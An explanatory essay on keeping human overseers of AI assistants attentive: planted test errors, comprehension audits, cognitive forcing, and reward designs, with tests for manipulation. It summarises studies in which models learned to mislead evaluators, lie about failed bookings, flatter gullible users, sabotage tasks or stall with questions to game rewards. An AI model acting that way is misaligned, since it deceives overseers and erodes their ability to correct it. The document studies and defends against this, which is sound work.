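A test that measures attention well doesn't necessarily improve it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave students who were searching for letters extra searches with common targets and feedback. This helped the students find more of the rare targets in the remaining searches. In two of the later experiments, the share they found rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%.

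When researchers planted only one of the two letters that students were looking for, the students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards things that resembled them. Errors planted in code therefore need to be as varied as the real ones.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, hoped that planted tumours could replace a second reader. They told volunteers that many of the images would contain planted targets, which were added until 44% of images had a target. In the more realistic of their two experiments, volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. In the other, volunteers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under the two-reader system. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. Becker and colleagues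 saw no rise in false alarms, but hardly anyone mistakes an L for a T, so their task left little room for one. Chen and Howe had only 13 or 14 first readers in each condition, but their task was closer to code review, where many harmless things look wrong.

Feedback can also backfire. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every search, probably because most of it confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A reviewer should therefore hear about planted errors they caught or missed, but not get confirmation after every ordinary approval.

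### Planting errors in an assistant's work

An organisation can adapt the airport procedure to code, invoices or permission requests. The deployer should run the programme, because it is responsible for the finished work and can keep records that the assistant can't alter. The assistant may write realistic errors if the deployer asks it to, but a separate system should keep the list of planted errors and remove them from the work.

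Reviewers should know about the programme but not about each planted error, since a test announced in advance doesn't measure their usual attention. Before the programme starts, they need to know roughly how often planted errors will appear, in what kinds of work, who will see the results and for how long. All 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues gave written consent, and none reported recognising a planted case. Concealing the individual errors is compatible with the five-question test because reviewers have agreed to the programme.

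Removing a planted error is harder in software than at an airport. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and blocked them from official reports, so a missed cancer could not affect a patient. A planted bug can spread if another agent builds on the faulty code or somebody copies it. The deployer should put the bug in a separate copy of the code that nobody can release, reveal it as soon as the reviewer decides, and then ask for a review of the real version. Permission requests are easier, because the deployer can display a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did in its trial with professional testers. The deployer should not plant errors during emergencies or handoffs, since a false problem could distract someone from a real one.

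Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted threat. Similarly, a code reviewer could find the planted bug and then skim everything else. To keep reviewers from dismissing real errors as tests, the deployer should have them treat every error as real until the system reveals otherwise.

### The flawed Linux patches

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could sneak security flaws into open-source software. Using false names and without asking permission, they sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They said that they had pointed out the flaws before any could enter the code, and the university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research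 on people.

The dispute became public in April 2021, when further poor patches from the same research group made maintainers suspicious. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Maintainers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier changes and found that most were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

The Minnesota researchers had a reasonable question and a plan for removing the flaws, but they lacked authority over the project and the agreement of the people whose time they were using. They could have asked the project's leaders to announce that tests would take place sometime in the following year. Such a warning would not necessarily have made the maintainers unusually careful. The radiologists agreed to take part and still missed 30% of the planted cancers, because the cases arrived slowly over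 nine months.

During the recheck, maintainers also doubted hundreds of honest patches because of a few dishonest ones, including work by people who had no part in the experiment. An assistant that submits thousands of changes would leave its overseers with far more to recheck.

### May an assistant make a deliberate mistake unasked?

There is some reason to let an assistant test its reviewer. The assistant is present when the reviewer approves 40 requests in a row, while the deployer may not notice for weeks. Deception can also work. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people found more real targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some.

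An assistant should never plant errors on its own initiative. Nobody else would have a list of them, and the assistant can achieve much the same purpose openly by pointing out that the overseer is approving work rapidly and offering to turn on review tests.

An even better reason is that permission to make deliberate mistakes would give an assistant an excuse for every real one. Suppose an agent weakens a password check and, when somebody notices, says it was testing the reviewer. If assistants may run such tests privately, the company can't tell whether this was a test, an accident or sabotage. The company can easily check the claim if only errors on the deployer's list count as tests, and it can investigate any error that isn't listed. This rule has to hold even when a private test would have done some good, because a single exception would make the excuse believable again.

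### What 1,000 reviews can reveal

Suppose one item in 500 has a real defect and the deployer plants errors in 2% of items. Out of 1,000 items, two have real defects and 20 have planted ones. The reviewer now encounters an error about once every 45 items instead of once every 500, but ten of every 11 errors are planted.

Someone has to review each of the 20 items again without the planted error, which takes 200 minutes. If inventing and checking each error takes another 15 minutes, the programme takes 500 minutes in all, or 5% of the original reviewing time.

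Now suppose the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 planted errors, or 70%. The standard error of a catch rate p measured on n planted errors is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10.

The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true catch rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 48% to 85%.

| Errors planted in 1,000 items | How often an error appears | Extra time | 95% interval if the reviewer catches 70% |
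|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 item in 500 | None | No useful estimate |
| 20 (2%) | 1 in 45 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 48–85% |
| 100 (10%) | 1 in 10 | 41 hours 40 minutes | 60–78% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything unread, but not to rank two colleagues. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors on average has about an 11% chance of finding 11 or fewer of the 20, and about the same chance of finding 17 or more. Two equally good reviewers could therefore score 55% and 85%. Estimating a reviewer's catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 planted errors. If 2% of items are planted errors, that means reviewing 16,000 items, which would take well over a year of full-time work.

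Airports have an easier task because screeners look at so many bags. Screeners in one study saw an average of 345 planted images in six months. Even there, Buser and colleagues calculated that it took an average of 214 images to reach a reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when scores have consequences for individuals. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. A software team can instead pool its results. Ten reviewers with 20 planted errors each would give a team average accurate to within about six points, if the errors vary enough. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, however, adding more will not correct the estimate.

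The direct benefit is small when real defects are this rare. If planting errors raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the reviewer would catch only 0.2 more real defects in 1,000 items. The 500 minutes would save time overall only if each missed defect took more than about 42 hours to repair. That assumes a larger gain than Becker and colleagues found in the two experiments above, where a quarter of the searches were planted. For most teams, the best reason to plant errors is to learn whether their review works.

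### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants looked at meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, using suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

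These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still followed many. They also liked the experience less, and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though they may need the help least.

A later study suggests that some of the gain may come from reluctance to agree with the AI. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The study was small and wasn't an exact replication. But a designer who measures only how often people reject bad advice would miss any increase in how often they reject good advice.

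Answering first suits questions with short answers, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. It makes less sense for a 900-line code change, because the reviewer has no opinion until they read it. Before opening the change, the reviewer could instead write down which parts of the program they expect it to affect. If they expected changes to the basket and receipts, a change to the refund rules would stand out.

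Forced delays prevent only some errors. Chen and Howe note that in easy searches, a delay or a chance to correct the answer prevents errors caused by pressing "absent" too quickly. In difficult searches, neither removes the rarity effect. An "undo" button is therefore a good remedy for a misclick, but a ten-second countdown won't help someone who has looked at the faulty line and thinks it is fine.

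The wording of the question may matter more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the rarity effect disappeared when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether there was one. The effect returned in another experiment when people then had to say whether the item they had picked was a target. An assistant might use this by asking, "Which of these 40 lines is most likely to be wrong?" and running extra tests to check the line the reviewer picks. Nobody has tried this with code, and it would be tiresome on every small change.

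Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking open questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" However, people can paste in an answer from another AI model, and it is easier to check an answer about one specific consequence.

### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch a planted typing error without understanding what the program does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing understanding directly. The proposal, published in October, is for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most new code and people approve work they may not have read.

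Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They would then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The team would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team could use AI tools to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one person would need to understand each important part, and the auditors would look for evidence that somebody understood it when the team approved it, not just on the day of the audit.

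The team could pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could explain that work. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions. The team could appeal, and the results would not count in performance reviews.

If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. With a rate of 5%, the chance is only 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Random audits are good at detecting a general collapse of understanding but may miss one badly understood component. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose some of the work they audit because it looks risky.

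Nobody has yet shown that these audits prevent harm. A team could explain its design perfectly and still overlook a faulty line, so an audit can't replace review. The promise of no personal consequences may also be hard to keep when everyone knows whose answers delayed a release. But unlike planted errors, the audits address the approval of work that nobody in the organisation understands. A small company could try a lighter version in which a colleague asks each reviewer to explain one approved change a month.

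### Breaks and rotation

How long someone can work well without a break depends on the work. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security, cites a study of screeners whose performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that radiologists mostly got better as they worked through a batch of breast X-rays. One likely reason is that they could look at each image for as long as they needed, unlike radar operators, whose signals disappear.

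*An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* found that breaks of five to ten minutes, with food, light exercise or mindfulness, improved speed and accuracy in groups such as flight crews and data-entry workers. But *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* says the evidence is often contradictory on how long people can work without a break. Short turns make sense for someone watching an agent's live log. A programmer reading code at their own pace is better off choosing when to stop, because a forced break halfway through a difficult change could make them lose track of their reasoning.

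Rotation brings in an overseer who hasn't already spent hours approving work, but it creates a handoff, so it works best between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would help them keep the skills they need for checking.

### When help becomes surveillance

A test produces information about the overseer, while an aid is meant to improve the decision they are making. Some methods do both, and an aid can become a test when someone other than the overseer starts reading the results.

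| Method | Test or aid | When it goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | A test, and an aid for the kinds of error planted | A manager disciplines someone over a few misses |
| Answering before seeing the AI's view | An aid | It applies to trivial decisions |
| Comprehension questions | An aid if only the overseer sees the answers, otherwise a test | The answers go to a manager without the overseer's knowledge |
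| Comprehension audits | A test of a team | The results enter individual performance reviews |
| Forced delays | A weak aid | The overseer can't skip them in an emergency |
| Breaks and rotation | An aid | The employer monitors people's faces or typing to decide who is tired |

Whether a compulsory pause is paternalistic depends largely on who would suffer from a mistake. Someone writing a program for their own photo collection may reasonably accept the risk of losing photos, so they should be able to switch off every pause and question. A hospital that requires a second look before anyone changes drug doses is protecting its patients, who haven't agreed to the risk. The hospital may insist on the pause even if the reviewer finds it annoying, but should drop it if it doesn't prevent errors.

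Surveillance is harder to avoid because useful tests leave records of how reviewers perform. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse oversight data to judge performance, and some airports already reward or penalise screeners based on their hit rates. Once pay depends on test results, reviewers have a reason to hunt for planted errors, warn each other about them and flag anything doubtful.

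A deployer can limit this by showing individual results only to the reviewer, giving managers the team's total and deleting the records after a fixed period. Safety-critical jobs may need an exception, because someone who keeps missing dangerous errors over hundreds of tests shouldn't go on approving work alone. The deployer should first compare that person's results with those of colleagues who have the same workload. If they all miss the same errors, the deployer should reduce the workload before retraining anyone.

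## Training an assistant to support attention without exploiting it

When every reviewer on a team misses the same errors, the assistant may have learned to make errors that reviewers miss. The way developers train it can cause this even if nobody intends it.

A model first learns to predict text, and developers then adjust it with ratings of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This score is called the reward. Developers need the second model because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer, but it also learns the raters' mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. An AI model can also do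 the rating. In Constitutional AI, which *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) summarises, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback then reinforces those principles. Users supply ratings too, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing each thumbs up, thumbs down and correction as training material.

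### What simple rewards teach

An assistant rewarded for approval learns to produce work that is easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers' approvals become training data, and the next version of the assistant gives overseers even less to question.

Whether the loop starts may depend on how many overseers are tired. Suppose an assistant can describe a risky change candidly or smoothly. Alert overseers approve 70% of the candid descriptions and 60% of the smooth ones, because they ask what is missing. Tired overseers approve 75% and 98%. If one overseer in ten is tired, candid descriptions get more approvals (70.5% compared with 63.8%). If half are tired, smooth ones do (79% compared with 72.5%). Smooth descriptions start to get more approvals when about 30% of overseers are tired, and they may then lead more overseers to stop reading.

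Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should train on approvals only if they audit those approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the assistant. They also propose checking whether an assistant's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. Developers could also collect ratings later, when the consequences are clearer. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this hindsight.

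Rewarding attention teaches an assistant to use the most alarming description that people still believe.

Rewarding only task success gives an assistant no reason to keep its overseer informed, unless the overseer's help changes the result. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a reward for correct answers is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. They trained a model this way on questions that required combining several documents. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but on unfamiliar kinds of question its stated confidence became less accurate, which would have given an overseer a worse guide to what needed checking.

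### Models that learned to mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on rewards that resemble hurried human judgement. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

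Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work barely became more correct. The share of wrong work that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task and from 30% to 48% for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But training had produced silent defects, because the model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator thought of.

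Wen and colleagues trained the programming model with rewards for passing the two simplest tests, not with human ratings. They chose those tests because evaluators tended to write simple ones. The result is therefore as much a warning about shallow automatic checks as about human approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

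*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because this earned a thumbs up. In another, users asked for advice about harmful habits, and only 2% were gullible enough to reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice, so its average behaviour looked fine.

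These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models were small even for 2024, and simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones. Similar problems have since appeared in products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preferences in the training data can bias the reward and, in turn, the model's behaviour.

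*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the company behind Cursor, describes a case closer to the problem of oversight. The company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases new versions as often as every five hours. Composer learned to send deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded examples with broken commands instead of scoring them badly. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

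A user would probably have seen those questions as conscientious. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than simulated tests because they are trying to get something done. That seems right when a model stops writing code, which users notice, but less so when it hides a defect they won't discover for months.

### Rewarding the overseer's correct decisions

Developers can reward an assistant when its overseer decides correctly, rather than when the overseer approves. To do this, they need cases with known answers, such as planted errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes using such cases to test people who approve agents' actions. Developers could also use the results for training if the reviewers had agreed to it.

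The choice of score matters. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are faulty. An assistant that frightens its overseer into rejecting everything has a perfect catch rate. One that lulls its overseer into approving everything produces 90% correct decisions. Neither trick works well if developers give faulty and sound cases equal weight:

decision score = ½ × (share of faulty work rejected) + ½ × (share of sound work approved).

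Both assistants now score 50%. An honest assistant scores 82% if its overseer rejects seven of the ten faulty cases and approves 85 of the 90 sound ones.

An assistant could still score well by announcing its verdict so confidently that the overseer just follows it. This works when the verdict is right, so training should include many cases in which the assistant is mistaken. The assistant might also learn to recognise planted errors and be helpful only when it spots one. Including real work whose faults were discovered later makes it harder for the assistant to tell when it is being tested.

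The main drawback is human time, because 20,000 decisions at five minutes each take about 1,670 hours. Developers will be tempted to simulate the overseer, but Jackson and colleagues found that the user was the hardest part of Composer's working environment to model. If the simulated overseer never tires, the assistant can't learn from it how to write for tired people.

### Charging for interruptions and rewarding useful questions

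An assistant rewarded for good decisions might ask its overseer about everything. Developers can prevent this by charging for interruptions. Zhang and colleagues used the following formulas to compare agents, but they could also serve as a training reward:

attention cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

utility = task result − λ × attention cost.

Reading effort and avoidability each run from 0 to 1, and λ is how much of the task result the user would give up to save one unit of attention. A question that scores 0.25 for effort and 0.2 for avoidability uses 1.45 units of attention. When λ is 0.03, that question is worth asking only if it raises the expected task result by more than 4.35 percentage points.

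The charge requires a judge for each question, human ratings to check the judge, and a value for λ, which differs between users. Annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, agreed with the formula 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort.

An assistant could lower its penalty by bundling questions. One message with five questions incurs at most three units, whereas five separate messages incur at least five. Applying the penalty to each decision the overseer has to make would remove that advantage. Compulsory questions carry no penalty, so the assistant could also present an optional question as compulsory. A separate model should therefore classify the questions. The most dangerous way to save attention is to stay silent about a serious fault, so serious flags should be exempt from the penalty, and the assistant should be penalized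 heavily for faults it hid.

A charge discourages bad questions but doesn't teach an assistant to ask good ones. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question according to how much the reply helps:

information gain = log(probability of the correct answer with the reply) − log(probability without it).

A separate model estimates both probabilities and stays fixed, so the assistant can't improve its score by changing how they are estimated. If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If the request is ambiguous, the assistant also gains 0.3 points for asking about it and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for not asking.

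This method needs correct answers, labels showing which requests are ambiguous, and someone to answer the model's questions. Li, Wu and Meng used a simulated user. On questions about financial tables, a model trained only on examples never asked for clarification. After training with the rewards, it asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, and its answers became much more accurate. Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so at those rates about six in ten of the requests it asked about would have been clear, which would annoy a busy overseer.

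The assistant could also earn points by asking for something it could look up, because the reply would still help. Combining the reward with Zhang and colleagues' penalty for avoidable questions would discourage this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds the condition that a question should be likely to improve what the agent does next. Composer's questions failed that test because they benefited the model by letting it avoid making the edit.

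### Scoring stated risks

Another approach is to reward an assistant for stating risks accurately. A scoring rule compares a stated probability with what turned out to be true. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is a common example:

penalty = (stated risk − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't. Suppose a file has a 5% chance of containing a fault. If the assistant says 5%, its expected penalty is

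0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475.

If it says 60%, the expected penalty is

0.05 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.35.

Suppose developers instead give the assistant one point whenever the overseer opens the file. The overseer opens it 40% of the time when the assistant states a 5% risk and 90% of the time when it states a 60% risk.

| Stated risk | Expected Brier penalty | Expected reward for an opened file |
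|---|---|---|
| 5% (true) | 0.0475 | 0.4 |
| 60% (exaggerated) | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The Brier score favours the truth, while the reward for opening the file favours the exaggeration.

Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer. On the document questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. A gap of 0.21 is still far too large for an assistant whose overseer uses its estimates to decide what to read, so developers should train the assistant on the kind of work it will do.

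They also need to know whether each fault existed, not just whether damage occurred, because a good warning that lets the overseer prevent the damage would otherwise look false. Somebody also has to check a random sample of the files that nobody opened.

A model can exploit a Brier penalty that is weighted too heavily by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose its answer has probability p of being right and it states p as its confidence. With one point for a correct answer and a single Brier penalty, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never negative. If developers double the penalty, the average becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model then does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

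Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With the doubled Brier penalty, one model's accuracy was 10% on hard document questions and 53% on easy ones, compared with 21% and 63% when they rewarded only correctness. With the single penalty, accuracy hardly changed. Some models trained with badly designed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The remedy is to keep the Brier penalty's weight no larger than the reward for a correct answer.

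The Brier score also barely penalises errors about rare disasters. Stating a risk of 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty. A logarithmic score penalises that error about 80 times as much, but at full weight it too can reward deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues avoid this by giving the score a smaller weight and limiting stated confidence to between about 0.5% and 99.5%, but an assistant under that limit can't report a one-in-a-thousand risk.

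### Grading pressure and teaching principles

An assistant can report accurate numbers and still use guilt or a false deadline to pressure an overseer. Developers can have another model grade each message for pressure, using a written rubric. The five questions about truth, emphasis, disclosure, agreement and purpose would be a good start. The grader needs the facts behind each message, and developers need to check its judgement against messages that people have labelled.

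Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having a model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to help, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's results on safety tests.

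If an assistant asks a polite question about the weather but doesn't mention a failed booking, a grader is unlikely to object unless it can see that the booking failed. Developers can also penalise the assistant for rating the same fault differently when the overseer is tired. The rubric should deduct points for leaving out a serious risk, or the assistant may learn to write bland messages to avoid seeming to pressure the overseer.

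Rubrics can't cover every trick, so some developers try to teach broader principles or a consistent character. Anthropic gives its constitution a central role in training Claude. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on invented documents that discuss the rules, then train them on the behaviour itself. They found that the same behaviour training could produce different values depending on the documents used earlier. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model, without human ratings, to reason about whatever principles it is given at the time of use. A hospital could give such a model its own principles on when to interrupt a doctor.

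Character training needs much less data about overseers, but a later reward can undo some of it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained one of OpenAI's open models on constitutions that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without the character training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the share was 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps it was about as high as without the character training. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other requests held the share to 65%.

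The character-trained models also made excuses for their harmful answers more often. In 92% of cases, they first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without that training. One described a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon". Williams and colleagues had already seen models justify manipulation by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant rewarded for getting files opened could similarly conclude that a false "critical" label is in a tired reviewer's interest.

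Character training still had some lasting effects. Khursheed and colleagues found that after training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models cheated less than the other model on written tasks unlike those in training. Their experiment used one fairly small model and deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that principles fail in ordinary training. They also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, whereas Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that teaching the reasons helped good behaviour carry over to new situations. Principles are probably most useful where no reward opposes them, so developers should correct a bad reward rather than rely on the assistant's character to resist it.

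### A combined reward and how it fails

Since each target has gaps, a team might combine several:

reward = T − 20M − 0.03A − B − P

- **T** is 1 if the assistant's work is sound when it submits it, and 0 otherwise.
- **M** is 1 if a serious fault gets past the overseer, and 0 otherwise.
- **A** is the attention cost.
- **B** is the Brier penalty for the stated risk.
- **P** is the grader's score for pressure, from 0 to 1.

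The weight of 20 reflects how much damage a missed fault can do. Together, the terms can reward a well-meant exaggeration, even though each looks reasonable on its own.

In the example of the file with a 5% risk, an overseer given the honest estimate opens the file 40% of the time. If opening it always reveals any fault, the chance of a missed fault is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. With the exaggerated estimate, the overseer opens it 90% of the time, so the chance is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

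| Term | States 5% | States 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault (−20M) | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Brier penalty (−B) | −0.0475 | −0.35 |
| Total of these terms | −0.6475 | −0.45 |

The other terms are the same if the grader detects no pressure. It may well detect none, because "I think there's a 60% chance of a fault here" is calmly worded and the grader doesn't have the true risk to compare it with. The exaggeration then scores about 0.2 points higher, so the term meant to prevent missed faults rewards the assistant for getting the file opened.

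The team could raise the weight on the Brier penalty from 1 to 10. Stating 60% would then no longer raise the assistant's score, but a smaller exaggeration would. If the overseer's chance of opening the file rises steadily with the stated risk, the assistant scores highest by stating about 9.5%, nearly twice the true risk, because a squared penalty is very small for small errors. The heavier weight also encourages deliberate failure. Even with an overseer who caught every fault, an assistant whose work had less than a 90% chance of being sound would score higher by breaking it on purpose and saying so.

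A better remedy is to separate the estimate from the message. The assistant first gives a numerical estimate of the risk, which developers reward only for accuracy, so nothing the overseer does can affect that reward. The assistant must then use the same number in its message. Rewards for good decisions can still shape the message's order, explanation and suggested test. The grader can also compare the wording with the number and flag a message that warns of imminent disaster when the estimated risk is 5%.

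### Should the assistant think about attention at all?

Some designers would take this separation further by training an assistant only to report truthfully and leaving the interface to decide what the overseer sees, when and how prominently. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget for software outside the model to allocate. It contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but the approach has clear practical advantages. An ordinary program can count the day's flags, hold minor ones until later and apply the interruption rule. The deployer can read and change the program's rules much more easily than a model's learned habits.

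Leaving attention to the interface also keeps the assistant from getting information it could exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can't exploit a particular rater's weaknesses. An assistant that has information about its overseer and learns from their reactions can learn to exploit that person's. Without data on which overseers are tired, it can't target them with its smoothest summaries.

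However, an interface can only arrange what the assistant gives it. An assistant trained only to be truthful could list all 30 changes to a company's software correctly and describe the important one as "updated the retention setting to 30 days". The interface could highlight that line or move it to the top, but the overseer still wouldn't learn from it that customers are about to lose their older backups. The assistant is in the best position to realise that the overseer won't understand the phrase and needs to know what it means for customers. Sometimes, as in an email, there is also no special interface to help.

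Mitchell and colleagues would let an assistant assess its user's behaviour so that it could adapt and avoid overloading them. This could help a tired overseer, but a badly trained assistant could use the same information to exploit them.

To write a clear report, an assistant needs information about what its overseer has to decide and which terms they understand, but not about how tired they are. Developers can therefore train it to explain risks well to many different readers without giving it information about those readers' state. The interface can handle timing, limits on minor flags and suggestions to take a break, since it can count 40 quick approvals as easily as the assistant can.

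This division works less well in a long conversation, where the assistant can see that the overseer has answered "yes" to everything within two seconds. Training it to ignore that would be wasteful, and possibly dangerous before an irreversible step. The assistant could mention the quick answers openly, provided its reward doesn't depend on how the overseer reacts and it doesn't change its estimate of the risk.

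Nobody has compared these designs with real overseers over months of work. Until someone does, it seems safer to keep the overseer's state out of training wherever the interface can support attention instead. Overseers may be quite satisfied with an assistant that has learned to exploit them, but they will complain about long reports and badly timed questions if it pays them too little attention.

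## Testing whether an assistant informs its overseers or manipulates them

Satisfied overseers are unlikely to complain of being exploited, so developers have to look for the problem themselves. They should start with scripted tests on the model alone, which are cheap. Tests with people come later because people's time is expensive, but their decisions expose faults that no script will.

### The same work under different conditions

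In a fixed-risk paired test, developers give the assistant the same piece of work several times and change only things that have no bearing on the risk. They don't need to know exactly how risky the work is, because identical work carries the same risk each time. For a code change that might delete customer records, they could vary three things:

- **The overseer's apparent tiredness.** In one version the history contains three careful reviews, and in the other it contains 40 approvals in 20 minutes.
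- **The assistant's reward.** One version scores it for accuracy and the other for getting files opened.
- **Whether it believes anyone is watching.** One version mentions that auditors will read the exchange, and the other mentions that nobody keeps a log.

Combining these gives eight versions. The assistant can reasonably write shorter sentences for a tired reader, but the probability it states, the severity label and the position of the warning should stay the same. Developers should ask the assistant for the probability that the work contains a fault, not the probability that it will cause damage. A tired overseer is more likely to miss a fault, so the probability of damage rises with tiredness, and an honest assistant could report that increase.

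Models give slightly different answers each time, so one pair proves little. If the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of two points is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 2)² ≈ 196.

Running 200 pairs takes little compute. Developers should also rerun the pairs with the largest shifts, because a model that exploits only a few people may barely change the average. One model, for example, encouraged harmful habits in the 2% of users who rewarded it.

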